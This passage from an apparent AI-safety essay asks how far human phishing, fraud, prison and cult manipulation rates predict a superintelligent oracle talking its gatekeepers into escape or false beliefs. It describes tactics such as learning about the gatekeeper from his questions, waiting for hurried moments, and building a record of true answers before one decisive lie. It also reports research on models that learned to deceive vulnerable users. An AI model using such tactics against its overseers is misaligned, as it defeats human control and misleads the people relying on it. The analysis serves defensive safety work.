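The gatekeeper can also take his time and ask a colleague. In *The Influence of Context on Response to Spear-Phishing Attacks*, Distler (2023) found that people's social surroundings helped them detect a phishing email, but that those who fell for it told nobody. A gatekeeper may likewise ask for a second opinion when he feels uneasy but probably won't if he is already convinced, so consultation would protect a panel better if it were compulsory for every important answer.

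### Reading with full attention

*SoK* (2022), a review of research on why people fall for phishing, concludes that it is unrealistic to expect office workers to always pay attention to their email, because their main aim is to get their work done. *Internet-based Social Engineering Attacks, Defenses and Psychology* (2022) describes a survey of 488 employees at three hospitals, in which those with heavier workloads were more likely to click on phishing links.

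Phishing rates probably overstate how often a gatekeeper would be fooled, because a gatekeeper's main job is to read carefully. *The design of phishing studies* gives some support for this. In a role-playing experiment with 117 people, those who knew the study was about phishing were significantly better at telling phishing emails from genuine ones.

Comparing laboratory results like these with click rates at work would not isolate the effect of attention. *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing* points out that a laboratory differs from a normal workplace even when participants don't know what the researchers are testing. People in a laboratory may have fewer emails to read, less to lose and a researcher to please.

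Full attention makes much less difference to the evidence from fraud and prisons, where people usually had time to think.

A gatekeeper's attention may also fade. The 2022 survey of social engineering reports that people become more susceptible as they get used to a task. People generally get worse at spotting a threat as it becomes rarer. If an oracle lied once in 10,000 answers, its readers would have very little practice at catching lies.

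### Skill, knowledge and timing

The oracle is assumed to be more persuasive than any human, so human success rates would underestimate its own if nothing else changed. Nobody can say how much the extra skill would raise them, but there is some evidence about the effect of knowing the reader. In the experiment by Czybik and colleagues, emails that humans had tailored to each recipient drew about six times as many clicks as generic phishing, and the hospital's messages were generic.

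An oracle without internet access couldn't look up its gatekeeper, but it might learn about him from his questions. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong argued that a superintelligence could deduce a huge amount from any question people asked it, and that they couldn't know how much they had revealed. From a chemist's questions, it might work out what he understands, what worries him and which colleagues he disagrees with.

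Tailoring could also weaken the protection people get from knowing that an AI wrote the text. In another study described in *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, telling people that an AI had written a message made hardly any difference when the message suited their personality.

An oracle could also make unusually tempting promises. Hydari and colleagues describe an experiment in which Tian and colleagues sent simulated phishing messages to 474 students. The results suggest that messages work better when they combine pleasant feelings with uncertainty, as the promise of a possible cure for a sick relative would. If the oracle could point to several cures that had already worked, its promise would be so believable that the rates at which people fall for fraud would probably underestimate how often they would give in to the oracle.

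Other advantages an oracle would have over a human manipulator are smaller than they sound. An oracle would not get tired, but a criminal gang can work in shifts and an inmate has years to spare. It would not fear prison, but an inmate is already in prison. The risk of getting caught might also deter an oracle, since Armstrong thought it would push one towards friendlier behaviour.

The ability to choose the right moment may matter far more. Distler found that people were more likely to act insecurely when they felt short of time and when the email asked for something they were expecting. The hospital sent its messages on about one day a month without knowing who was busy. Suppose a gatekeeper is in a hurry on one day in 20, and would give in to a particular request 10% of the time on those days and 0.1% of the time on other days. A researcher who tested him on random days would measure a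 rate of about 0.6%. An oracle that could recognise a hurried question would wait for one and succeed 10% of the time, about 17 times as often.

### Trust built by true answers

A fraudster has to fake his record, so an independent check can expose him. Markopolos could not reproduce Madoff's returns because the trades had never happened. An oracle could instead build its record from real successes, such as molecules that work and proofs that are valid, so every check would give people another reason to trust it.

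A good record rules out some kinds of dishonesty but not others. Suppose a gatekeeper begins with three possibilities in mind:

- There is a 50% chance that the oracle is honest.
- There is a 40% chance that it lies in 5% of its answers.
- There is a 10% chance that it will tell the truth until one decisive occasion and then lie.

His colleagues then check 100 answers and find them all true. An oracle that lied 5% of the time would have only a 0.6% chance of giving 100 true answers, so the gatekeeper can almost rule it out. The chance that the oracle is honest rises to 83%, but the chance that it is waiting for a decisive occasion to lie also rises, from 10% to 17%, because both kinds of oracle would have given the same 100 answers. Another thousand true answers would hardly change either figure.

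Few people would reason like this. Most would conclude that the oracle was reliable and start checking its answers less, as the guards at Clinton did with their nightly rounds. They would also have to take many answers on trust, because scientific claims can be slow to check.

A project needs a test that an honest oracle would pass and a patient liar would fail. One possible test is to leave something valuable where the oracle could take it against instructions. Armstrong thought such traps were important during early development but nearly useless against a superintelligence, which would recognise them. He also suggested putting the same question to several different oracles that couldn't communicate, so that a lie would work only if they all told the same one. This could catch a patient liar on the decisive occasion, if the oracles had different aims and the question had one right answer.

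Manipulation success rates measured after brief contact, including those from the experiments with AI, are probably much too low for an oracle with a long record of true answers. However, true answers also offer some protection, because a chemist who has spent five years studying an oracle's sound explanations may have learned enough to recognise an unsound one.

### Whether the oracle would try

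All the human rates describe what happens once someone has decided to manipulate another person, but an oracle might never decide to manipulate anyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed that escape would bring their imagined oracle more reward than anything else, and that at least one possible answer would lead to it. They chose these assumptions because a design that is safe in the hardest case should also be safe in easier ones. This is a sensible way to test a design, but it doesn't show how likely an oracle is to try to escape.

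If there is a 10% chance that an oracle would ever try to manipulate its gatekeepers, and a 40% chance that it would succeed if it tried, the overall risk is 4%. Evidence about human manipulators can help estimate only the chance of success.

Memory could also change the risk a great deal. Armstrong suggested resetting the oracle after each run, which would prevent some long-term plans. An oracle that forgot each conversation could not spend two years cultivating a gatekeeper as an inmate might, so evidence from prisons and cults would overstate its chances. But the gatekeeper would still remember earlier conversations and bring the trust he had formed in them to the next one. He might also undo the reset by pasting in old answers to save time.

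Limits on memory work best if the oracle's reward also doesn't depend on later conversations. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that an oracle rewarded for several answers together might give some that are safe individually but dangerous in combination. In their example, designers are confident that any message of up to five binary digits is safe. Two five-digit messages have 1,024 possible combinations, and nobody has established that all of them are safe.

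Even an oracle with no plan to manipulate anyone could learn manipulation in training. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models to win approval from simulated users, much as a developer might train a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

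The users were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how many real people would have given in. But it does show how developers could miss the problem in testing. If 2% of people are vulnerable, a trial with 50 randomly chosen users has a 36% chance of including none of them.

An oracle can also change events just by making accurate predictions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) warns that an oracle built to give the answer most likely to come true may phrase it as a self-fulfilling prophecy. If it predicts that a bank will fail, for example, frightened customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. People who ask about future dangers usually want a warning that helps them prevent the predicted harm.

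Armstrong and O'Rourke built a small model of this problem with 26 imaginary companies. When investors saw an oracle's prediction, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. If a company would have made 6 and the oracle predicted 6, the actual profit was 7.8, so the prediction was wrong. Only a prediction of 10.5 would have come true. An oracle rewarded for accuracy in such a world would learn to inflate profits by 75% without making a false statement.

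The evidence from human social engineering doesn't cover influence without a manipulator. Training gatekeepers to notice flattery or false urgency wouldn't help them with an honest forecast. *Dreams of Friendliness*, an essay about oracles, raises the related concern that an oracle might not consider the consequences of its answers or care about them as its users do. It might then answer a question correctly and say nothing about a harmful side effect.

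The table sets out all these differences. The sizes are rough judgements, because nobody has measured most of them.

| Difference | Human rate is | Evidence most affected | Likely size |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reader knows who is writing | Too high | Phishing, pretexting | Large for passwords and access, small for beliefs |
| No face, voice, romance or cash in advance | Too high | Prisons, cults, visits in person | Large for prisons |
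| Records, colleagues and time to think | Too high | Fraud, prisons | Moderate if colleagues see everything |
| Checking is the reader's whole job | Too high | Phishing | Large at first, smaller as attention fades |
| Greater skill and knowledge of the reader | Too low | All, especially generic phishing | Unknown, but tailoring by humans raised clicks sixfold |
| A long record of true answers | Too low | Experiments with brief contact | Possibly the largest |
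| Answers the reader can't check | Too low | Phishing, pretexting | Large for open scientific questions |
| Believable promises of cures or wealth | Too low | Fraud | Moderate |
| No fatigue or fear of punishment | Too low | Pretexting | Small |
| Freedom to wait for the right moment | Too low | Rates measured at random times | Large if the oracle can recognise the moment |
| Whether the oracle has a reason to manipulate | Either | All | Decisive, since without one it makes no deliberate attempts |
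| Whether it remembers earlier conversations | Either | Prisons, romance scams, cults | Large for slow manipulation |
| Harmful influence without intent | Either | None, since human studies leave it out | Unknown |

These effects can't simply be added up, because one difference can cancel another. For example, a long record of true answers is likely to make the gatekeeper less attentive.

### When the human rate is a minimum

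The argument that gatekeepers will fail at least as often as people already do assumes that the oracle could do whatever the human manipulators did. If it can't, only some of their successes are evidence of what it could do. Let h be the human success rate, and let r be the share of those successes that would still have happened if the manipulators could only do what the oracle can. If the oracle is at least as skilled as they were with the methods it has, its success rate is at least r × h. The argument therefore gets weaker as r falls from 1 towards 0.

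For phishing and pretexting, r may be very small, because almost every attempt relied on a false identity. The nurses obeyed a stranger because they thought he was a doctor. If he had said he was a possible enemy of the hospital, probably none of them would have gone to fetch the drug. These studies show that people comply with requests that seem routine, but they don't set a minimum for an oracle.

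However, a low minimum is not reassuring in itself, because it means only that phishing rates are weak evidence about an oracle, whose true rate could still be higher than any of them.

Fraud is better evidence because investment victims often knew whom they were dealing with and thought carefully about the offer, and the whole deception could take place by phone or letter. A skilled oracle could probably have managed much of it in writing. Fraud therefore supports the claim that attentive people can talk themselves into a serious mistake. But nobody knows how many people hear a typical fraudulent offer and turn it down, so fraud doesn't give us a rate to apply to gatekeepers.

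The prison cases show that confining a manipulator and warning the staff are not always enough. But romance and money played a part in so many of these cases that the measured rate is a poor minimum estimate for an answering system. If only a tenth of the compromises could have happened without either, a measured rate of 0.2% a year would give a minimum of 0.02%.

Cult recruitment also depended heavily on the company of other members. A few people joined the Unification Church after doing no more than reading its scripture, so r for text alone is not zero, but it is probably tiny.

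In the AI-box games, by contrast, the person playing the AI had no advantage that an oracle would lack. The gatekeeper knew who was writing and what that player wanted, so r is close to 1. But the games are too few and too badly recorded to give a value for h.

The argument is strongest for changes of opinion. An existing AI has already changed the views of people who knew it was the author, and a more persuasive successor should do at least as well with similar readers. Gatekeepers have much more reason to be suspicious, so this result doesn't set a lower bound on how persuadable they are. The evidence applies more directly to an oracle's attempts to instill a false belief than to attempts to obtain a password, and a false belief is the security failure that a project would find hardest to notice.

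### Adjusting the phishing rate

The hospital experiment shows how hard it is to estimate r, even with excellent data. Hospital staff clicked on 12.7% of the messages. To apply this rate to a gatekeeper, one would have to remove the clicks that depended on impersonation or inattention.

Ho and colleagues give enough detail to group the ten messages by supposed sender.

| Supposed sender | Messages sent | Share that drew a click |
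|---|---|---|
| The hospital's IT department | 17,651 | 1.8% |
| The hospital's human resources department | 54,927 | 17.8% |
| A stranger sharing a document | 57,647 | 9.3% |
| A traffic authority | 17,676 | 18.6% |

Leaving out the messages that impersonated the hospital lowers the rate from 12.7% to 11.5%, and leaving out the traffic authority as well lowers it to 9.3%. But every remaining message also had a false sender, including a supposed doctor and someone who appeared to work for a financial institution, so excluding all false senders would leave no messages.

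Staff clicked far less often on messages from the supposed IT department than on messages from strangers. This is probably because the stories differed, as they did between the enrolment and vacation messages, rather than because posing as a colleague makes an attacker less convincing. Comparing the groups therefore doesn't isolate the effect of impersonation either.

Inattention is just as hard to correct for. The hospital recorded whether people opened a message but not how carefully they read it. Unopened messages also have to be excluded, because a gatekeeper reads everything. If the hospital's staff opened only 35% of their messages, as staff did at the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, they clicked on about 36% of those they opened. Excluding unopened messages therefore nearly triples the click rate, and allowing for careful reading would then lower it.

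Suppose researchers somehow established that 80% of the clicks would not have happened if people had known the true sender, and that 80% would not have happened if they had read with full attention. If both conditions were met, the share of clicks remaining would depend on how much these two groups overlapped. It would be 20% if they were the same clicks, 4% (20% of 20%) if the two causes were unrelated, and zero if the groups overlapped as little as possible. For messages that people opened, the remaining click rate could therefore be anything from zero to about 7%.

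The overlap is probably large, since a false sender is one of the main things a careful reader notices. A large overlap would put the answer nearer the top of the range, but the range depends on two invented figures of 80%.

An employer could measure how much disguise and distraction matter by sending phishing messages to four groups of staff. Two groups would be told which messages came from a hostile sender, and two would not. In each pair, one group would have nothing to do but read the messages, while the other would also have its usual work. Even this would show only how well a phishing message works without its disguise. A manipulator who had to write under its own name would choose a method that didn't need a disguise, such as a long argument or a useful favour, rather than a fake notice about vacation policy. The experiment would not measure how often such methods succeed.
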